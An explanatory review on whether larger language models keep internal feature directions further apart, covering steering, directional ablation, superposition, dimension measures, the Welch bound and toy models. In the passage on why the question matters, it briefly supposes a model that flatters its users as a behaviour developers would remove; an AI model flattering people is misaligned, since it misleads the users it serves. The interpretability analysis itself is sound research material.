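# Whether larger language models have more separable internal feature directions

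## Feature directions, model width and the hypothesis

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Inside the model, each input token has a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn computes something from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's vector. The number of entries in the vector, written $d$, is the model's width.

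Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that $d$-dimensional space: the more of the concept there is in a text, the further the vector lies along the direction. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's internal vector for the text $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the amount of property $j$ in that text, and $w_j$ is the feature direction for the property. Directions are easy to edit, which raises the question of whether the edits get cleaner as models grow.

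### Sentiment as an example

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, filled a film review template with either two positive words (such as "incredible" and "enjoyed") or two negative ones (such as "horrible" and "hated"). They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and subtracted its average over the negative reviews from its average over the positive ones. This method is called difference-in-means, and the resulting vector, $r$, is a sentiment direction.

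They also tried four other methods of finding a sentiment direction. They compared the results by cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\|b\|)$, which is 1 when directions $a$ and $b$ coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Below, "overlap" means this number. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the five sentiment directions overlapped by 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and by no more than 0.024 with a random direction, so the methods found roughly the same direction.

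The simplest use of such a direction is to read it by measuring how far an activation lies along it. A linear probe is a classifier or regression trained to do this. Tigges and colleagues found that the most extreme token readings on the difference-in-means direction agreed with GPT-4's labels 80% of the time.

One can also steer the model by adding a multiple of $r$ to the residual stream while it generates text. When the model was given the opening of an enthusiastic review, adding larger and larger negative multiples made its completions steadily more hostile, though they stayed mostly coherent.

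Directional ablation, a cruder method, subtracts from every activation its component along the direction: $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1. On a standard set of one-sentence film reviews, ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at telling positive from negative. A loss of that size would take a model from 90% accuracy on a two-way choice to about 60%.

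A single direction may not hold the whole concept. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shared sentiment direction plus further structure that depends on how a text uses the sentiment, so ablating the shared direction may remove only part of the concept.

### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more than $d$ features must therefore let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Language models almost certainly have more features than dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, in addition to abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most.

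Shi and colleagues give a small example that shows why superposition works when few features are active at once and how it can fail when more are. Three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, reading along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Discarding the negative readings gives exactly the right answer, even though three features share two dimensions. But if all three features are equally active, the vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from no features being active.

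### The hypothesis

Suppose that the sentiment direction overlaps slightly with directions for formality, for irony and for thousands of other things. Ablating it then takes a little from each of them. The drop in sentiment accuracy is the on-target effect, the one the experimenter wanted. A change in anything else is an off-target effect, and where it does harm (worse arithmetic, say, or clumsier prose) it is collateral loss. The natural hypothesis about size has three links:

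1. Larger models are wider.
2. Wider models keep their feature directions further apart.
3. Removing one direction therefore does less harm to everything else.

Liu and colleagues provide most of the evidence for the first two links in the hypothesis. They found that squared overlaps between the token vectors in a model's output layer fall roughly in proportion to $1/d$. For the third link, the benchmark paper *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering one safety-related behaviour shifts others. It proposes superposition as the simplest explanation, but says that nobody has established it as the cause.

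Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest this conclusion, or something close to it, in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 towards and away from refusing requests, and noted the layer at which each worked best. The two best layers were two apart in the 7-billion-parameter model, one apart at 13 billion, and the same at 70 billion. From this they suggest that larger models may have more finely distributed features and that one could steer them "more precisely". The evidence is thin because it covers only three models and one behaviour, and the argument is based on the number of layers rather than width. Their main result was that steering got weaker with size, and weaker steering will also have smaller side effects, whether or not the features are more separable. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in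 Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) compared a 3B with a 70B Llama and attributed the larger model's smaller side effects more to general resistance to steering than to independent features.

The hypothesis matters in practice for correcting models. A developer who finds that a model flatters its users would want to remove the flattery and keep the tact, the knowledge and the willingness to help. If the hypothesis is right, a correction with unacceptable side effects in a small model may have almost none in a large one, and experiments on small models overstate the side effects. Much of the research uses small models. For example, in *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted difference-in-means directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as formality and casualness, using six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters each. If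 the hypothesis is wrong, using larger models won't reduce the side effects, and people will have to find better directions or better ways of editing.

### Three meanings of "separable"

"Separable" can mean at least three things here. A feature may be *readable*, meaning that a linear probe can decode it. Its direction may be *near-orthogonal* to those of other features, meaning that the overlaps are close to zero. Or the feature may be *causally independent*, meaning that changing it does not affect other behaviour. The hypothesis requires causal independence, but much of the evidence people use to assess it concerns readability or near-orthogonality.

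Features can be readable without being near-orthogonal. Let the sentiment direction be $(1, 0)$ and the formality direction be $(1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$, so that their overlap is 0.5. A probe that reads along $v = (1, -1/\sqrt{3})$ gets 1 from the sentiment direction and 0 from the formality direction, so it recovers sentiment perfectly, whatever the formality of the text. Ablating the sentiment direction would still weaken formality, because it would remove the part of the formality direction that lies along $(1, 0)$.

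Real probes can also classify well when their directions are rather poorly estimated. With only eight stories for each side of a concept pair, the vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues extracted already told new stories apart well (a median score of 0.81 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But two vectors for the same concept, from separate sets of eight stories, overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.47, putting them more than 60 degrees apart. With the 1,000 stories per side that they ended up using, vectors from separate halves of the data overlapped by more than 0.99. Noise can therefore mislead anyone measuring separability, because it tends to make an estimated direction look closer to perpendicular to other directions than it is.

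A poor probe score is also weak evidence. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two rare features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. A linear probe can explain at most half the variance of either feature, but a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost completely.

The step from near-orthogonal to causally independent fails for a different reason. Overlap is measured at one layer, but behaviour also depends on all the layers after it. If a model works out a star rating from the sentiment of a review, ablating sentiment will change the rating, as it should, however little the two directions overlap. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures how well geometry predicts steering. It assumes that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference-in-means direction, and uses the cosine with that direction to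 predict how well fourteen other directions should steer, with the side effect held fixed. Across six combinations of model and concept, the predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00, so the assumption is a good first approximation. For sentiment, however, the part of the push orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction also had an effect. Some directions steered a Llama model 1.29 times as strongly as difference-in-means, where the prediction was 1.12, and a Qwen model 1.51 times as strongly, where the prediction was 1.19.

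A direction that accurately decodes a feature does not necessarily control the model's behavior. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text, and tried to steer which one it followed. The vector that should have worked best if good decoding were enough scored 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The highest steering score in the same set-up was 0.530.

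Still, the senses are related. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong correlation between how cleanly a concept's activations separate and how well the concept can be steered, even after controlling for layer and dataset. Readability is therefore a useful hint about on-target effects, but a much weaker one about off-target effects, which a concept's own separation score does not measure.

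### How much wider larger models are

The first link is the easiest to check, and it holds less generally than one might expect.

Most of a standard model's parameters are in weight matrices whose sides grow with the width $d$, and each layer has its own set. The parameter count $N$ is therefore roughly proportional to $d^2$ times the number of layers. Since developers usually add layers as they widen a model, $N$ rises faster than $d^2$. Liu and colleagues fitted $N \propto d^{2.52}$ to the Chinchilla models, a family that DeepMind trained in 2022 to study scaling. By this fit, a model with ten times the parameters is only about 2.5 times as wide ($10^{1/2.52}$), which leaves a factor of about 1.6 for depth. Because depth and capability usually increase along with width, comparing a small and a large model of the same family doesn't by itself separate the effects of the three.

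The table below lists the shapes of several models. The Llama figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), except those for the two smallest models, which come from *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). The figures for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, come from its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The last two rows draw on Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of open models, and the model card for *Kimi K3*.

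| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | all | 16 | 2,048 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | all | 28 | 3,072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | all | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | all | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | all | 126 | 16,384 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 43 | 4,096 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 61 | 7,168 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 61 | 7,168 |
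| Meta's October 2026 model | 816B | 42B | 62 | 8,192 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 93 | 7,168 |

Among the Llama models, width does increase with parameter count. From 3B to 70B, the parameter count grows about 23-fold and the width 2.7-fold, a bit less than the 3.5-fold increase that the Chinchilla exponent would give. But there are exceptions even among dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token). Raschka lists a 30B model from IBM with 64 layers and a width of 4,096, the same width as the 8B Llama.

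Liu and colleagues remark that scaling above 70 billion parameters "seems to focus on increasing depth". The 405B Llama is a counterexample because it is twice as wide as the 70B but has only 1.6 times the layers. In the large open models of 2025 and 2026, width has stopped growing, but most of the new parameters haven't gone into depth.

The extra parameters have gone into experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many alternative processing blocks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (8 out of 256 in DeepSeek-V3). According to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), a typical layer of that model has 11.5 billion parameters, 11.3 billion of them in the experts. Every expert reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so adding experts does not change its width $d$. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times the parameters of V3 but the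 same width and number of layers. DeepSeek added the parameters by raising the number of selectable experts per layer from 256 to 384 and making each one 50% larger.

The hypothesis needs "larger" to mean "wider", because otherwise its first link, from size to width, fails for the largest models. Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters as the 70B Llama but a narrower residual stream. If width is what keeps directions apart, K3 should have no advantage. The active parameter count predicts width better than the total does, but not very well. K3 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same width, yet K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion.

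In some recent models, depth and width can each be counted in more than one way. According to Raschka's catalogue, GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so its depth could be counted as 78 or 106. *DeepSeek-V4* introduces a similar ambiguity in width. It replaces the single residual stream with four parallel streams that the model mixes as it runs, a design called hyper-connections. V4-Pro carries 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers per token from layer to layer, but each layer takes in a blend of only 7,168. Whether $d$ should be 7,168 or 28,672 depends on whether one intends to remove the direction from the blend that a layer takes in or from the four streams.

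## How many dimensions larger models use

A model's width is only an upper limit on how many dimensions its activations use. Activations in a model with 4,096 numbers per token might use far fewer than 4,096 dimensions, and extra width would then do little to keep feature directions apart. The second link of the hypothesis holds only if larger models use the extra dimensions.

### Two ways to count dimensions

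One layer's activations on many texts form a cloud of points in $d$-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the cloud varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th direction, the linear effective dimension is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k \ge 0.99\,(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)$$

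It is the size of the flat subspace that holds nearly all the variation.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move without leaving the cloud. Points on a coiled wire have a linear dimension of three but an intrinsic dimension of one, because only their position along the wire varies. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a single curve can bend through all of them, so its linear dimension can be in the thousands while its intrinsic dimension is still one. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that from early layers to late ones, intrinsic dimension fell in most models while a measure of linear dimension rose.

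A common estimator of intrinsic dimension, TwoNN (for "two nearest neighbours"), works as follows:

1. For each point, measure the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest.
2. Take the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$.
3. Find the dimension $m$ that makes the whole set of ratios most likely.

The ratio $\mu$ of the distances to a point's second and first nearest neighbours depends on the dimension $m$ because the volume of a ball grows as the $m$-th power of its radius. If the points have roughly even density, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches out to the second nearest. The chance that it lies within half that radius is $1/2^m$, which is one half in one dimension and about one in a thousand in ten. In general, $P(\mu > t) = t^{-m}$. For $N$ points the best estimate is $\hat m = N / \sum_i \ln \mu_i$, so ratios close to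 1 mean a high dimension. The density only has to be roughly even as far as the second neighbour, so bends on a larger scale have little effect on the estimate.

### Measurements across the Pythia models

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both dimensions in seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI trained all seven models on the same text collection, The Pile, so differences in training data do not affect the comparison. For each dataset, Lee and colleagues took five samples of 10,000 sequences, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and averaged the dimensions over layers.

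On 17-word sequences from The Pile, linear dimension rose by 81 for every 100 dimensions of added width (correlation above 0.99). Intrinsic dimension also grew with width (correlation 0.95), but very slowly, and stayed on the order of ten. Between the 70M model (width 512) and the 6.9B model (width 4,096), the fitted lines give an increase of about 2,900 linear dimensions and six intrinsic ones.

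Most of the experiments used artificial sentences built from a template with twelve slots (a nationality, a job, an animal and so on), each with its own list of fifty words. Lee and colleagues cut the number of independent choices from twelve to six, four or three by tying neighbouring slots together. Both the linear and intrinsic dimensions fell as the number of choices fell. Neither dimension equals the number of choices, since going from three choices to twelve raised the intrinsic dimension by about 25. On these sentences, the linear dimension rose by 36 to 46 for every 100 dimensions of model width, and the intrinsic dimension had no significant relationship with width.

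Shuffling the words of each sentence made intrinsic dimension collapse but raised linear dimension. Linear dimension also grew faster with width, by about 62 for every 100 dimensions of added width. Lee and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning and linear dimension reflects surface variety. A high linear dimension is therefore weak evidence that a model has many well-separated concepts.

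Other studies have also found low intrinsic dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it peaked at 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. Intrinsic dimension typically rose through the early layers and fell in the later ones. In larger models, it tended to peak earlier and end at a lower value.

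### What the extra dimensions contain

The 99% threshold makes the linear result look stronger than it is. Suppose 50 of a model's dimensions share 95% of the variance equally, and the other 5% is spread evenly over all the remaining dimensions. The table below shows what happens when this model becomes four times as wide. Its last row is the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, another common measure of linear dimension, which gives most weight to the largest components.

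| Measure | Width 1,000 | Width 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 95% of variance | 50 | 50 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 810 | 3,210 |
| Participation ratio | 55 | 55 |

The 99% count grows by 80 for every 100 dimensions of added width, almost the same rate as in Pythia on The Pile, even though the added dimensions contain only haze. The other two measures don't change.

Real models show some of the same pattern. In *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, barely changed with a ninefold increase in parameters, going from 237 to 235. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) used the participation ratio to measure dimension in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda measured how activations varied from prompt to prompt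 after removing the direction of the token the model was about to predict. On 224 short questions, ten instruction-tuned models had an average dimension of about 4, and Guda found no significant correlation with width.

These numbers depend heavily on the prompts. A more varied set of open-ended prompts raised Guda's average to 13.6, and the increase depended on how many different items the set contained. The count also cannot exceed the number of prompts, which was between 84 and 224 here, so these sets could not have revealed thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues also tried the participation ratio but declined to interpret it because it was lower than the intrinsic dimension, which should be impossible for a true linear dimension. The participation ratio corresponded to only 60–80% of the variance.

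The measurements suggest that the strongest directions change little as models widen and that most of the growth is in low-variance directions. The hypothesis could still hold, because low-variance directions can matter. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) found that difference-in-means directions tend to lie in the low-variance part of the space in five families of models. Guda found that interventions on the low-variance remainder disrupted the models' output. So models may be able to use the added dimensions to separate concepts, but counting dimensions cannot show whether they do.

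The flat intrinsic dimension also doesn't show whether larger models have more separable feature directions. Suppose a model represents 10,000 features, but any one text activates only about ten of them. Near that text, activations can vary in only about ten ways, while a different text has a different ten. The intrinsic dimension would then be about ten regardless of how many features the model had or how far apart their directions were.

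If activations lie on a curved surface with a few dozen dimensions, inside a space with thousands, editing them may be difficult. Moving an activation in a straight line in almost any direction will take it off the surface, and later layers will then receive a vector unlike those they received in training. A wider model doesn't obviously avoid this problem, because the extra width adds far more directions that leave the surface than directions that stay on it.

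### Geometry organised for prediction

It might be more useful to ask what a layer uses its dimensions for than how many it uses. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026), Xu proposed a measure called Subspace PGA, which builds on the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score (a logit) for each possible next token. Some directions affect those scores much more than others, and these more influential directions together form a readout subspace.

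Subspace PGA tests whether the distances between a layer's activations align with this readout subspace better than with random subspaces of the same size. Roughly, it checks whether texts that are far apart in the layer are also far apart in the ways that matter for predicting the next token. Xu applied it to seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, and three models from other families. The alignment peaked in the intermediate layers, at 9 to 24 standard deviations above chance.

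In the late layers, models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost the alignment during training, even as their predictions kept improving, while models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Xu attributes this to a trade-off over limited capacity, in which a few dominant directions in the narrow models drift away from the readout subspace. These directions account for so much of the distance between activations that they hide the predictive structure that remains. Removing them restores the alignment.

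This is one of the clearer differences between small and large models, but it concerns alignment with the output, and two concepts could both align with the output while overlapping heavily with each other. The split also falls between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, which differ in both parameter count and width, and no Pythia model has a width between theirs. The restoration result suggests that small models are better organised than their raw distances imply. Anyone who compares the late layers of a small and a large model without removing the dominant directions could mistake this masking for a lack of separate features.

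A further weakness of distances is that an edit that is small by that measure isn't necessarily safe. In November 2026 Xu replaced the preprint with a different paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), which examines the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. Replacing a text's component along these directions with an average value moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, yet altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. The most likely token changed in 25–48% of texts, against 10–29% for the random changes. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, "cup" and "glass" may have nearly equal scores, so a tiny shift between them decides the prediction. The result held in ten models with up to 8 billion parameters.

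### Outlier dimensions and anisotropy

Dominant directions are common, and some are single coordinates of the residual stream with very large values, known as outlier dimensions. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found activation values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, compared with a maximum of around 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

One such coordinate can sharply lower a dimension count. Suppose there are 1,000 independent coordinates, of which 999 have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 400. The large coordinate has 99.4% of the variance, so the linear effective dimension is 1 at a 99% threshold and about 840 at 99.9%. Lee and colleagues found this problem in Pythia-160M, where fewer than 50 components were enough to reach the threshold for shuffled text in some middle layers. Raising the threshold to 99.9% reduced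 the problem there too.

Whether the dimension collapses in the middle layers depends on the model family. Li and Subramani found that in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of components held 90–95% of the variance in the middle layers, before the dimension recovered near the end. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2, the dimension declined gradually instead. The Pythia result seems to conflict with the steady growth that Lee and colleagues found in the same family. One paper sampled the last token in a sequence and the other sampled chosen words within sentences, which may explain the difference.

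In the collapsed layers, linear probes could still detect whether a noun was plural or a verb was in the past tense, but adding a difference-in-means vector was less effective at changing a classifier's prediction of these features. Li and Subramani trained that classifier on the activations, so their test doesn't show what text the models would have generated.

Cosines have a related problem called anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tendency for activations to lie in a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions, so that even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. Researchers have attributed this to the training objective, the effects of rare words and the attention mechanism.

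Large shared values are enough to give unrelated texts a high cosine similarity. Suppose the activations of two unrelated texts each have 1,000 coordinates of typical size 1 and a dot product of 0, so their cosine is 0. If both activations gain one more coordinate equal to 100, the dot product becomes 10,000 and each squared length becomes 11,000, so the cosine rises to 0.91.

Difference-in-means directions avoid this version of the problem, because subtracting one average from another cancels whatever is constant, but an outlier that varies from text to text can still distort them. With the standard deviation of 400 from the earlier example and 100 texts on each side, chance alone would typically put the two averages about 57 apart along that coordinate. If the real difference between the concepts has a length of 10, the estimated direction will mostly follow the outlier. The direction for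 any other concept will too, and the two will seem to coincide or to be opposites. Noise spread evenly across coordinates has the opposite effect, making directions seem closer to perpendicular than they are.

The measured overlap depends on whether an experimenter first subtracts the average activation, rescales the coordinates or drops the outliers. Bernas and colleagues note that some earlier conclusions about anisotropy rest on brittle measures. Comparing a raw overlap of 0.3 in a Qwen model with 0.1 in a larger Llama model therefore reveals little about the effect of size.

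Effective dimension also depends on training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that it changes direction over three phases of training, so two models of the same width can differ because one trained for longer. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also strongly influence effective rank, a similar measure. Comparisons within one family, such as Pythia, are therefore much better evidence about the effect of width than comparisons between families, though even they need a check for outliers.

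## How overlap between unrelated features falls with width

Geometry shows how far apart a wider model could keep its feature directions. If the directions of unrelated features were random, their overlaps would shrink as width grew, and on average no other arrangement would make them much smaller. Counting dimensions cannot show whether trained models behave this way, and there is less evidence on that question.

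### Random directions

Take two random directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Their overlap is $u \cdot v$. Rotating both together leaves it unchanged, so rotate them until $u$ lies along the first axis. The overlap is then just $v_1$, the first coordinate of $v$. Because $v$ has length 1,

$$v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_d^2 = 1$$

All $d$ coordinates have the same distribution, so the square of each has expected value $1/d$. The overlap is as often negative as positive, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt d$.

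The typical overlap between two random directions is about 0.022 at the width of the 1B Llama (2,048) and 0.0078 at that of the 405B (16,384), so an eightfold increase in width makes overlaps 2.8 times smaller. Overlap falls even more slowly with parameter count. By the Chinchilla fit, ten times the parameters would make random overlaps only 1.6 times smaller.

Overlaps much larger than $1/\sqrt d$ are rare. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the standard result that, for vectors with random entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt d$, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs among $n$ directions, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is at most $n^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. For 100,000 random directions, there is a 99% chance or better that no pair overlaps by more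 than about 0.13 at width 3,072, or about 0.08 at width 8,192.

The number of directions that fit below a fixed overlap grows exponentially with width under that formula. If the overlap limit is 0.15, a billion random directions fit at width 4,096 and about $10^{19}$ at width 8,192, again with 99% certainty.

All of this is about unrelated features. Concepts that are related in meaning can overlap far more, whatever the width.

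### The Welch bound

Training does not place directions at random, so it might in principle find a better arrangement. The Welch bound limits how much better. For any $n$ vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$, the largest overlap between two of them (ignoring its sign) is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

Shi and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Put the dot products of all pairs into an $n \times n$ matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$.
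2. The vectors lie in $d$ dimensions, so at most $d$ eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $d$ are equal to $n/d$, which gives $n^2/d$.
3. That sum equals the sum of the squares of all the matrix entries. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least $n^2/d - n = n(n-d)/d$ for the squared overlaps.
4. There are $n(n-1)$ entries off the diagonal, so the mean squared overlap is at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$. The largest squared overlap cannot be below the mean.

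A set of vectors that meets the bound exactly is an equiangular tight frame. "Equiangular" means every pair has the same overlap, ignoring sign, and "tight" means the vectors cover all directions evenly. The three directions at 120 degrees in the first section are an example, because the bound for $n = 3$ and $d = 2$ is 1/2 and each overlap has that size. Such frames can exist only when $n$ is at most $d(d+1)/2$, which is about 4.7 million vectors at width 3,072 and 34 million at width 8,192.

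Suppose a model has 100,000 features. At width 3,072 the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100{,}000 - 3{,}072}{3{,}072 \times 99{,}999}} \approx 0.0178$$

and at width 8,192 it is 0.0106. Random directions have typical overlaps of 0.0180 and 0.0110, so even perfect training could reduce the typical overlap by only about 2% at the smaller width and 4% at the larger.

The bound applies to the average over all pairs, so width nearly fixes the minimum average overlap, but training can still affect which pairs overlap. For example, it might put two features that often occur together at right angles and let two that never occur together share a direction.

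### Interference when many features are active

An overlap of 0.01 sounds harmless, but a text may activate many features at once. If feature $j$ is present with strength $x_j$ and has the direction $w_j$, reading the activation along $w_i$ gives

$$\hat x_i = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other active features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) approximate its variance as the product of the number of active features, their mean squared strength, and the mean squared overlap.

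With 100 active features of strength 1 and random directions, the interference has variance $100/d$ and a typical size of $10/\sqrt d$, which is 0.18 at width 3,072 and 0.11 at width 8,192. This is only ten times the typical size of a single overlap because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If all 100 overlaps had the same sign, interference would reach 1.8 at the smaller width and 1.1 at the larger, more than the signal from a feature of strength 1.

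Reducing interference from 0.18 to 0.11 can sharply reduce false detections. Suppose a decoder counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. If interference is normally distributed, an absent feature passes this threshold with a probability of about 0.3% at width 3,072. With 100,000 features, that gives about 280 false detections per text, compared with 100 features that are actually present. At width 8,192, the expected number of false detections is 0.3. Directional ablation has no threshold, so its side effects may fall much less steeply with width.

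### Toy models of superposition

To see how training arranges feature directions, researchers use networks small enough to inspect completely. Liu and colleagues adapted a toy model that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. Its input is a list of $n$ feature values, most of them zero. A matrix compresses the list into $d$ dimensions, with $d$ much smaller than $n$, and the same matrix expands it again. The model then adds a constant to each output and sets negative results to zero. It is trained to reproduce the original list. Each feature's direction is its row in the matrix, so researchers can calculate the overlaps directly from the weights.

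Most experiments used 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. A larger set used 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions. Some features occurred more often than others, as words do in language. Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay, the penalty on large weights. They also tried negative weight decay, which pushes every feature's vector towards length 1.

With a strong penalty, superposition was weak. The model gave roughly the $d$ most frequent features their own perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, so its error depended on how often the dropped features occurred. Extra width let the model represent more features but did not separate the existing ones further, since they were already perpendicular.

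With a negative penalty, superposition was strong. The model kept all the features, but the features overlapped, so most of the error came from interference. Squared overlaps fall as $1/d$, so the error should too. In the larger set, the error fell as $d^{-1.01}$, $d^{-1.0}$ and $d^{-0.89}$ for three very different patterns of feature frequency.

Under strong superposition, the features split into two groups. Frequent features, of which there were far more than $d$ and up to about $d^2/2$, had vectors longer than 1 and a mean squared overlap close to the Welch bound. Rare features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps, which in some models were close to 1 and hardly shrank as $d$ grew. Liu and colleagues say that the two-group picture is too simple, and that rarer features probably get smoothly less room.

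Guo and colleagues also found that more frequent features have less interference, because they effectively occupy more dimensions. If feature $i$ effectively occupies $h_i$ dimensions (usually well below 1), its squared overlaps with all the other features add up to about $1/h_i$.

This weakens the hypothesis for uncommon concepts. The average overlap can fall as $1/d$ even if rare features stay close together at every width. If a behaviour that a developer wants to remove depends on a feature that was rare in training, extra width may not have separated that feature from its neighbours.

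### Overlaps in real models

Liu and colleagues then measured overlaps in four families of language models: OPT (125M to 66B parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 72B), Pythia (70M to 12B) and four sizes of GPT-2. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix (the unembedding). They scaled every token's vector to length 1, computed the overlap between every pair, and averaged the squared overlaps.

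The averages fell roughly as $1/d$, as they would for random or evenly spread vectors. But Liu and colleagues call these data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them, so there is no measured exponent. The models had many more tokens than dimensions, yet every token's vector was well above zero length, so all the models were in strong superposition.

The exponent they do report, 0.91 ± 0.04, is for loss, the models' prediction error on text. They fitted the loss on four text collections as $C/d^{0.91}$ plus a constant that could differ for each combination of model family and collection. The toy model predicts an exponent near 1 under strong superposition if feature frequencies are not too uneven, and token frequencies in the four collections met that condition.

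Loss is indirect evidence about overlap, and it also depends on depth, which usually grows along with width. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) tried to separate the effects of width and depth by fitting loss as a constant plus three terms: one proportional to $1/d$, where $d$ is width, one inversely proportional to the number of layers, and one proportional to training time to the power −1/3. The formula fitted both Pythia and the Chinchilla models well, though they consider the evidence on width and depth weaker in Pythia, which covers a limited range of sizes. The main fits also fixed the exponents at their predicted values, so they test whether the theory is consistent with the data more than they measure how loss depends on width. Loss may instead fall as a power law because of power laws in the data, which Liu and Gore describe as the mainstream view.

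A more serious limitation is that these are vectors for tokens in the output matrix, while the hypothesis is about concepts in the middle layers. The directions people want to remove, such as those for flattery or refusal, do not correspond to any single token. Shi and colleagues similarly say that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but do not show what makes loss fall throughout the network.

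Tokens may also become a worse proxy for concepts as models grow. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. The share of dictionary features that responded to a single token fell by about two-thirds with each tenfold increase in parameters. This rate comes from only three models, so it is weak evidence about others.

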